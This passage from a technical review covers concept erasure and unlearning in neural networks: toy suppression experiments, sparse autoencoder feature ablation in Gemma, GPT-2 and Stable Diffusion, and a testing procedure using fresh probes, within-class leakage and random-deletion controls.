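The edit therefore stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), the smallest maximum stretch possible for a linear edit that keeps A and deletes B. The factor is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, and grows without limit as the directions converge. Anything else that lies along s, such as noise or a third concept, grows by the same factor. At ρ = 1 or −1, no linear edit can keep A and delete B.

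Networks can also learn opposite pairs without having them imposed. In a separate experiment where the networks learned their own encoders, A and B ended up almost opposite (a cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs. When the researchers changed the data so that A and B never occurred together, the count rose to 116 of 240. The change also made both features slightly rarer, so mutual exclusion may not explain the whole increase.

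### Restoring one bias

In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed while they suppressed B, so h necessarily kept its information about B. They wanted to know how little it would take to restore B in the output. They measured B's recovery by the AUROC of its output, which is 0.5 if the output doesn't distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it.

Across 100 networks with A and B on one axis, the average AUROC after suppression was 0.505. When the researchers reset B's bias to its saved pre-suppression value, AUROC rose to 0.815. At a threshold giving about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. A comparable set of 30 networks had scored 0.853 before suppression, so resetting this one number restored most of the ability to rank inputs. The outputs were still poor estimates of how much B was present.

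This is partly because the training objective never required the network to lose B. With 16 outputs, the loss for a true value t and an output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. A network that divided its B outputs by 17 would satisfy the objective and still rank every input as well as before. In practice, training pushed most B outputs below zero, and ReLU hid them by setting them to zero.

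A rise in the output doesn't prove that B has returned. As a control, the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which also makes hidden negative scores visible. An invented example shows why this fails. Suppose B's score after suppression is 0.5 × B − 0.5 × A − 1, and restoring the bias changes the −1 to 0.

| Input | Score after suppression | Output with ReLU | With absolute value | With ReLU and restored bias |
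|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1, A = 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B = 0, A = 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B still raises its own score, but all the scores are negative, so taking absolute values reverses their order and makes the output highest when only A is present. In all 100 networks, the absolute value ranked every input with only A above every input with only B, and on mixed inputs its AUROC was 0.159. But on inputs that contained B, its average error was 0.229, almost the same as the 0.223 with the restored bias, so testing only those inputs would have made both changes appear to work equally well.

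When A and B share an axis, even the best decoder can't recover B perfectly, because h contains only the difference between them. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. But B can be recovered without a shared axis, since restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.811 when A and B started at right angles.

The result depends more on the network's design. In a version with an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538, because the layer before the output had changed too. Another version replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut negative scores to zero. Suppression made B's outputs about 20 times smaller but left AUROC at 0.851, so the network appeared not to respond to B, although its output still ranked inputs almost as well as before.

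### What happens when the encoder changes too

When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder along with the decoder, restoring the bias no longer raised AUROC, which stayed at 0.501. The length of B's column in the encoder had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023, so B hardly changed h. The AUROC of a linear probe on h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

The penalty on B's output was not needed for this effect. The researchers took networks whose B outputs had been suppressed, unfroze the encoder, and continued training in three ways.

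| What the network trained on | Length of B's column afterwards |
|---|---|
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always set to zero | 0.2000 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 |

B's column shrank because B interfered with the other features. B occurred independently of them, so it couldn't help to predict their values, and its contribution to h acted as noise. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the error on the other outputs is

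> error without B + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where n is the number of those outputs, v is B's column, σ² is B's variance and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction of h. The second term is never negative, and training can reduce it by shrinking v.

This explanation requires B to be independent of what the network keeps. A correlated concept can help the network produce the remaining outputs, so training may preserve it. In the web biographies, gender helps to predict profession, so continued training on profession wouldn't necessarily remove gender the way continued training removed B.

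Some information about B survived even here. Gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear classifier made of many small decision trees, detected B from h with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Much of the remaining signal may come from inputs in which all 15 other features are absent, which make up 0.9¹⁵ = 21% of cases. For these inputs, h is exactly zero without B and tiny but nonzero with it. A probe that used only this difference would score about 0.68. Adding a little random noise to h reduced the trees' score to 0.502, which is consistent with this explanation. Texts and photographs always contain other features, so a real network may not leave this trace.

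### A language model that understands French but doesn't write it

Real language models show a similar gap between output and knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) switched off a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3, a Google language model, and tested how well the model could produce, understand and translate French. The ablation suppressed the production of French but left comprehension intact, along with general reasoning as measured by MMLU. The researchers conclude that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

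That is the right reading of this edit, but it doesn't show that deleting features can never remove knowledge. A feature that promotes French output is probably only one of several related to French, and switching them all off might impair comprehension too. Some comprehension could also survive through proxies, since French and English share many written words, such as "information" and "question".

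The ablation also leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which also studies Gemma 3, notes that the length of this error relative to the representation limits what such experiments can establish. An error with 1% of the representation's squared length is still a tenth as long as the representation.

Other experiments confirm that a few features can strongly control the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer of two older Gemma models switched their output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, with up to 90% success. In *LangFIR* (2026), removing the directions of language-specific features made a model much worse at predicting text in the target language but hardly affected other languages. Removing English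 features, however, changed almost nothing at most layers. The researchers suggest that English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features.

A model can become worse at predicting text without understanding it less. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that suppressing language features in Llama 3.2 1B affected how well the model predicted text but did not reliably change its accuracy on XWinograd, a multilingual test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

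The gap also appears when people change a model's weights instead of its features. *Machine unlearning* means making a trained model forget particular data or knowledge. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that after unlearning, a classifier's features still distinguished the supposedly forgotten classes, but its last layer no longer matched those features. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found that common unlearning methods for language models create neurons that hide the unwanted knowledge. Later training can bring much of it back.

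### Giving a concept its own dimension

All these edits require finding a concept in a network that has already been trained. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* instead assigns the concept a dimension during training, so that deleting the dimension should delete the concept. The experiments try to delete the concept of red from a small autoencoder, which compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then rebuilds the colour.

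Training adds three things to the usual reconstruction loss:

1. **Normalization.** The network rescales every representation to length 1, so all colours lie on a sphere.
2. **Separation.** A penalty on pairs of representations that point in almost the same direction spreads the colours over the sphere.
3. **Anchoring.** For examples labelled red, the loss includes 1 − z·v, where z is the representation and v is the first axis. This draws red towards v.

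About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a red label, and training did not fix where the other colours sat relative to red. After training, the researchers permanently deleted red by setting all weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The error on pure red rose from 0 to 0.33, which is what a random colour would give on average, but the error on cyan also rose, to 0.34.

Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, and the network had probably placed it at the other end of red's axis, as the smaller network did with A and B. Anchoring drew red to the axis, but nothing kept other colours away from it. Subtracting the component along v while the network ran did not harm cyan, which doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the published formula removes negative components as well as positive ones.

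The researchers reserved the dimension for red by adding penalties that push every colour away from it. These penalties start strong and weaken during training, so the anchor can pull red into the empty space. Deleting the dimension now raised the error on red to 0.34 and left the errors on cyan, lime, purple, black, grey and white unchanged to two decimal places. The error still rose for colours close to red, roughly with the cube of their similarity to it, so a colour half as similar would have about an eighth of the error. This is arguably what deletion should do for a concept without sharp edges, since orange is partly red.

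These figures come from the best of 60 training runs, and the researchers chose that run partly for how precisely the deletion targeted red. Results varied considerably more between runs for permanent deletion than for subtracting the component. The test also shows only that the old decoder can't rebuild red. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder may produce unusually small values for red before it rescales them to length 1. If so, a probe that measured the length before rescaling could still detect red, but nobody trained one.

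### One feature per concept in an image generator

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, applied a similar idea to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Feature splitting spreads a concept such as "cats" across several autoencoder features, which makes the concept hard to delete. Cassano and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder to give each concept a single feature.

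The method starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and assigns each concept to the feature that responds to it most distinctively. Training then continues with a loss of −log σ(a) for each concept in the prompt, where a is the assigned feature's input before ReLU and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This trains the feature to respond strongly when its concept is present. Another term penalizes correlations between features for objects and those for artistic styles. To delete "cats", a user multiplies the cat feature's activation by a negative number while the model generates an image.

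The assigned feature came to represent its concept. A simple classifier given only this feature recognised objects almost as accurately as one given all the features. This shows that the concept is present in its assigned feature, but deletion also requires it to be absent everywhere else. The assignment loss doesn't penalize copies in other features, though a general penalty on activations discourages them. A better test of deletion would be to train the classifier on all the features except the assigned one.

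Attacks on the edited model suggest that much of each concept survived. Cassano and colleagues searched for short strings of text that would make the model draw a deleted object when added to the start of the prompt. A classifier failed to find the object in 73.3% of images before the attack, but in only 28.3% afterwards. SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder, did worse, with its rate falling from 26.2% to 2.2%. Cassano and colleagues call their method robust to adversarial attacks in the 2026 conference version of *SAEmnesia*, which is true only in comparison with SAeUron.

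The training reorganizes only the autoencoder, although their summary for general readers also describes the method as reorganizing the image generator's internal memory so that each idea has its own drawer. Stable Diffusion's weights stay the same, so anyone who can run the model without the autoencoder gets every deleted concept back. *CRISP* (2026) addresses this weakness in language models by training a small number of weights so that the model itself suppresses the chosen features. This makes the edit harder to switch off, but the method still relies on finding the right features.

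### Damage to neighbouring concepts

It is less clear whether a dedicated feature protects other concepts. The table below compares methods for deleting one of 20 objects. The first column gives the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the deleted object, and the others give the classifier's accuracy on the remaining objects and on artistic styles. The last row is a newer method from *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

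| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, measured by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron, as reported by Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate, Kim and colleagues' method | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The two teams disagree about SAeUron's scores. Cassano and colleagues found an inconsistency in how its public code computed them, so they measured it again. By their figures, SAEmnesia removes more of the target than SAeUron and does less damage, and it leads by 9.2 points in the average of the three scores. By Kim and colleagues' figures, SAEmnesia removes more but harms the target's neighbours more, and its lead is only 1.6 points.

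Damage also accumulates over successive deletions. When Cassano and colleagues deleted nine objects one after another, average accuracy on everything meant to be kept fell to 60.9% with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron.

Kim and colleagues allow a concept to use several features but train the autoencoder to keep the feature patterns of different concepts distinct. For each image, they average the features over the regions that the generator associates with the concept's name. A *contrastive loss* then makes these averages similar for images of the same concept and dissimilar for images of different ones. They also add a layer to the encoder, because a single layer was not flexible enough to separate concepts that looked alike. On a smaller set of test objects, the contrastive loss alone raised the share of successful removals from 58% to 84%, and adding the layer raised it to 96%.

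This helped most with combinations, such as deleting dogs in cartoon style while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other subjects. Style and object consistency in the next table measure how well a method preserved images that match only part of the deleted combination.

| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
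| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

SAEmnesia was at a disadvantage because Cassano and colleagues didn't design it for combinations. SAEParate learned from labels for each combination and put extra emphasis on separating partial matches, such as a dog in another style. Labeling each combination is possible with 20 objects and 50 styles, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added kind of concept.

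The features that SAEParate selected for different objects no longer overlapped, which explains why deleting one object did so little harm to others. This lack of overlap doesn't show that the selected features contain everything about their object. Kim and colleagues report that the method withstood attacks designed to restore deleted concepts, but the limitations they list include feature splitting and absorption, because the selected features may capture only part of a concept.

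Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) have since questioned whether intervening on features is safe at all. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, they tested the assumption that isolated features can control what an image generator draws. Kim and colleagues describe the paper's remedy as replacing the parts of the image representation that contain the target, because changing the features directly can produce activations the model never normally has.

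### From toy models to correlated concepts

A large language model can represent a concept in many more places than a colour autoencoder can. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, *residual connections* carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. An anchored dimension at one layer would not stop information from bypassing it, and the paper on concept anchoring leaves open whether the method can prevent this. Anchoring also has to begin early. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether supposedly forgotten features could be restored in image classifiers. It found that features from the original training survived even when researchers retrained a model from its pretrained weights without the unwanted data. A team that starts from someone else's pretrained model may therefore be too late to confine a concept to one place.

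The more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly avoid correlated concepts. In Samanta and colleagues' network, B occurred independently of the features to be kept. The colour autoencoder was trained on random colours, in which the amount of red is independent of the amounts of green and blue. The prompts for the image generators combined the same objects with many styles, so a painting's style was only weakly related to whether it showed a cat or a dog.

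Suppose a model trained on the web biographies had gender anchored to its own dimension. Even if that dimension held all the information about gender beyond what profession reveals, and deleting it harmed nothing else, the remaining dimensions would still represent profession, and profession alone predicts gender.

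## How can one test whether a concept is gone?

After gender is deleted, a probe may still predict it from profession alone. A probe may also miss information about gender that remains, either because the probe is too weak or because the traces of gender cancel out in the data it uses. The following procedure guards against both problems.

1. Train new probes of several kinds on the edited representations.
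2. Train separate probes within each main-task class.
3. Test on data in which the concept and the main task are uncorrelated.
4. Include inputs that lack the concept.
5. Repeat the measurements after random deletions of equal size.
6. Measure other concepts, especially those correlated with the target.

### New probes after the edit

A model's output is a poor guide to what its representations contain. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested image classifiers after machine unlearning. With four of the methods, the classifier recognised at most 0.02% of images from the forgotten class. A linear probe on its representations still recognised 70% to 83% of them, far more than a probe on a classifier retrained without that class. The retrained classifier is a better reference than chance because a network can learn features that distinguish images of a class it has never seen.

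A probe trained before an edit is also not enough to show that a concept is gone, because it can miss information that remains. Simai and colleagues edited the representations that the language model Qwen2.5-7B computes for toxic and harmless prompts. One of their edits, activation addition, adds a fixed vector to a representation. After this edit, a probe trained on the original representations classified 99.4% of the toxic prompts as harmless. But new probes trained on the edited representations distinguished toxic from harmless prompts with 100% accuracy, up from 86.8% before the edit. The edit had probably shifted the two kinds of prompt differently, which made them easier to separate.

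New probes can also miss information that is still present. In the single-encoder test of Obliviator, neural networks missed gender information that a support vector machine found. Simai and colleagues trained each neural probe three times from different starting points and reported the highest accuracy, because a bad training run can produce the same low accuracy as missing information. For bottleneck models, the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues provide a similar check on individual concept values.

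### Leakage within task classes

Linear probes can fail to predict gender across a whole dataset yet predict it easily among people in the same profession. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth measured this on the surgeons and nurses in Bias in Bios. They applied each erasure method to BERT's representations, then trained one logistic regression to predict gender among surgeons and another among nurses. For each test biography, they used the probe for the person's true profession. A recruiter who knows people's professions could predict their gender the same way.

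Their leakage score is

> 2 × balanced accuracy − 1,

where balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the men whom the probe identifies correctly and the women whom it identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that called every surgeon male would be right 85% of the time.

All the edits in the table passed the overall linear test, with a score below 10%, or a balanced accuracy below 55%. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy for profession. TCR-ERA is Pont and Garth's own method, which trains a small network to suppress the linear trace of gender while preserving the linear trace of profession.

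| Edit | Gender, linear probes within professions | Gender, nonlinear probe overall | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.9% | 78.8% |
| LEACE | 95.1% | 98.1% | 59.5% |
| SPLINCE | 94.6% | 97.5% | 59.0% |
| TCR-ERA | 91.8% | 97.8% | 86.5% |
| Obliviator | 86.4% | 93.4% | 58.2% |
| INLP | 77.6% | 93.6% | 59.5% |
| KRaM | 58.7% | 76.6% | 44.0% |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the right profession still identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. KRaM leaked the least but did the most damage to profession information. Among the settings that passed the linear test, Pont and Garth chose those that best preserved profession information, so the table doesn't show what the nonlinear methods can remove at full strength.

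He and colleagues found much weaker linear leakage within classes on chest x-rays and celebrity photographs. The surgeons and nurses are closer to the four-value example, where a task label y and a concept z agree 90% of the time and LEACE leaves the number u = y − 0.8z. A linear probe trained on all the cases gives z = +1 a probability of 50% every time. Within each class of y, a single threshold recovers z perfectly:

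| Class | u when z = +1 | u when z = −1 | Rule for z = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | u below 1 |
| y = −1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | u below −1 |

The overall test misses this because the differences within and between the classes cancel out.

The within-class test is needed even with a more flexible probe. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, the task was to detect toxicity and the concept was whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. After KRaM was applied, a nonlinear probe on all the comments scored 11.4%, while linear probes within the two task classes scored 22.9%.

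### Data without the correlation

Among the test biographies of surgeons and nurses, 88.5% are of male surgeons or female nurses. After TCR-ERA, a linear classifier still got the profession right for 92.7% of people, so at least 88.5 − 7.3 = 81.2% of people both fit this pattern and have a correctly predicted profession. Guessing "male" for each predicted surgeon and "female" for each predicted nurse would therefore be right at least 81% of the time. Yet the linear gender probe scored 1.9%, barely above guessing. As in the four-value example, training does not find the accurate linear rule.

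He and colleagues call that leakage "imputation", and it remains after any edit that keeps profession readable. One can exclude it from the measurement by testing on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

However, balanced data cannot replace the within-class probes. If y and z are independent in the test data, the best single threshold on u is 75% accurate, while using a separate threshold for each class is 100% accurate.

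Breaking the correlation in the test data also reveals damage to the main task. Pont and Garth tested LEACE on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds whose backgrounds matched the bird in 95% of training images but only half of test images. Overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. The worst group must have been waterbirds on one of the two backgrounds, each of which makes up 11% of the test images. Each landbird group makes up 39%, so 13.7% accuracy on either one would have pulled overall accuracy below 67%. Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score relies on such minority groups for the same reason.

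### Inputs that lack the concept

The old probe's 99.4% on toxic prompts would be expected if it now called every prompt harmless. A test must therefore also include harmless prompts and check whether anything still distinguishes them from toxic ones. The absolute-value control in Samanta and colleagues' network shows the opposite error, in which a suppressed concept seems to return when one looks only at inputs that contain it.

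The same precaution applies to sparse autoencoder features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for the GPT-2 autoencoder feature whose direction best matched each one. One feature was the best match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Someone who examined that feature only on astronomy texts could easily label it "astronomy" and delete it without checking what it does in legal texts.

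### Random deletions of equal size

Any large enough edit will make both the concept and the task harder to predict. Elazar and colleagues could have mistaken general damage to BERT for evidence that it relies on grammar if they had not compared their edit with removing random directions.

A random deletion should remove as many directions as the chosen one and move the representations as far on average. The random edits in the LEACE experiments matched only the number of directions. For autoencoder features, one can draw random features that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

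A single random deletion can be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to compare the chosen deletion with many random ones. If the chosen deletion were no different from a random one, the chance of it having a larger effect than all 19 of 19 random deletions would be 1 in 20. Deleting a different concept that is equally correlated with the task would be a stricter comparison, because random directions seldom overlap with the task.

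### Damage to other concepts

General quality checks are too coarse to find damage to concepts close to the deleted one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that tests of edited image generators mostly use everyday scenes with little connection to the deleted concept. The edits often also delete concepts with similar shapes or contexts, and these tests miss that damage. Measures of overall similarity between the old and new representations have the same weakness. For the waterbird pictures, Pont and Garth's measure stayed above 85% after LEACE, although the worst group had lost most of its accuracy.

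For single features, Bal proposes a measure called *ablation specificity*. One presents inputs that contain the target concept, sets the feature to zero and computes

> specificity = average drop in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs.

A specificity near 1 means that the ablation affected the target no more than anything else. Bal measured specificity on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The median was 134 for a well-trained autoencoder and 68 for a deliberately poor one.

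The scores on GPT-2 were far lower. Only seven of the 83 concepts had a feature that met even a lenient standard, and the median specificity was 1.6 (95% interval 0.05 to 5.3). Seven features are too few for a firm conclusion, but the median is consistent with the average selectivity that Mueller and colleagues found when they raised features, about 2.4 on this scale.

An average can also hide serious damage to one concept. With 31 other outputs and a specificity of 134, the changes in those outputs add up to 23% of the drop in the target, and all of that change could be in a single output. The largest side effect is therefore worth reporting too. A deletion can also have high specificity and still be incomplete. An ablation that removed only 1% of a concept and changed nothing else would have infinite specificity.

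A simpler explanation for a specificity of zero, and usually the right one, is that the feature was never active when the concept was present. In the well-trained toy autoencoder, one autoencoder feature matched two network features that pointed in opposite directions. It was active on every input with the first and on none with the second, although its direction matched the second almost perfectly (a cosine of 0.9997, ignoring the sign). Deleting it had a specificity of 535 for the first and zero for the second. Recording how often a feature is active when the concept is present would reveal such cases before any ablation.

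### Why a feature's score does not predict its ablation

People usually choose which features to delete by scoring how well each feature's activations predict something. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether these scores predict how deleting a feature changes a model's answer. They used four language models and eleven kinds of task, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers.

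In one example, Gemma-2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a statistical importance test had ranked first of 39 raised this to 0.353. Deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter as large.

One reason for the mismatch is that the probe and the ablation act on different parts of the text. In the main comparison, the probe uses the representation at the last position of the prompt, while the ablation switches the feature off at every position except the first. Suppose a feature is active on "Turkey" but not on "speak". At the last position there is nothing to switch off, so the probe implies that the ablation will change nothing. But the model may have used the feature at "Turkey" to work out the language, in which case deleting it there changes the answer.

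Guo and colleagues compared the probe with a prediction based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the representation. To estimate the ablation's effect, they multiplied the gradient by the edit at every position and added up the results. The second column of the table shows how often the probe implied no change or a negligible one where the gradient implied a larger one. The other columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely.

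| Model | Probe misses the effect | Direction correct, gradient | Direction correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 30% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 97% | 35% |

Of the 217 missed effects, 213 came from features that were never active at the last position. Some of those effects were small, since the cut-off for counting an effect was a thousandth of a standard deviation in the answer's log-probability. The probe's last column also looks worse than chance partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong.

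Letting the probe use the average over all positions reduced the share of features it missed to at most 2%. But it still exaggerated the size of the effects, and it got their direction wrong for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average. Correlated features also cause errors. If a representation contains two identical copies of a number and the model uses only the second, the first predicts the answer just as well, but deleting it has no effect on the answer.

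The gradient is therefore a better guide to which features affect an answer, at least for edits small enough that the model responds roughly in proportion. It does not measure how much of a concept remains after the ablation, so the probes are still needed.

### What a failed probe cannot show

If a probe scores 50% on 400 balanced test examples, its true accuracy could still be almost 55%. Ruling out anything above 51% takes about 10,000 examples. The within-class tests are harder because the informative groups are small. The surgeon and nurse data contain only 434 male nurses for testing, and the waterbird data only 56 waterbirds on land for training. A probe's failure to learn from 56 pictures would be weak evidence that the background information was gone. Training the probe on increasing amounts of data is a useful check. If its accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, the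 low score may reflect a shortage of examples.

The wrong kind of probe can miss information even with more training data. Another edit that Simai and colleagues tested, MiMiC, matches the average and covariances of one group's representations to those of the other. New probes on the edited representations detected toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy. When the researchers first inverted the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations. The edited representations still contained the information, but the probes had failed to extract it. An edit with an exact inverse deletes nothing, so it makes sense to check for an inverse before training any probes. Simai and colleagues' own edit has no exact inverse, and probes scored 77.1% on it, but a better probe might still score higher.

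Chance accuracy is not always the right target. The topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that lowered every probe to 50% would have had to destroy information about topics. MiMiC's score of 71.3% looked ideal, which makes it a good example of why one overall score is not enough.

Whether it matters that profession still predicts gender depends on why gender was deleted. For a profession classifier that ignores gender, it is acceptable for the representation to reveal as much about gender as profession does, and only the within-profession probes need to fall to chance. But if the goal is to publish the representations without disclosing anyone's gender, the information that profession reveals about gender is also a leak.
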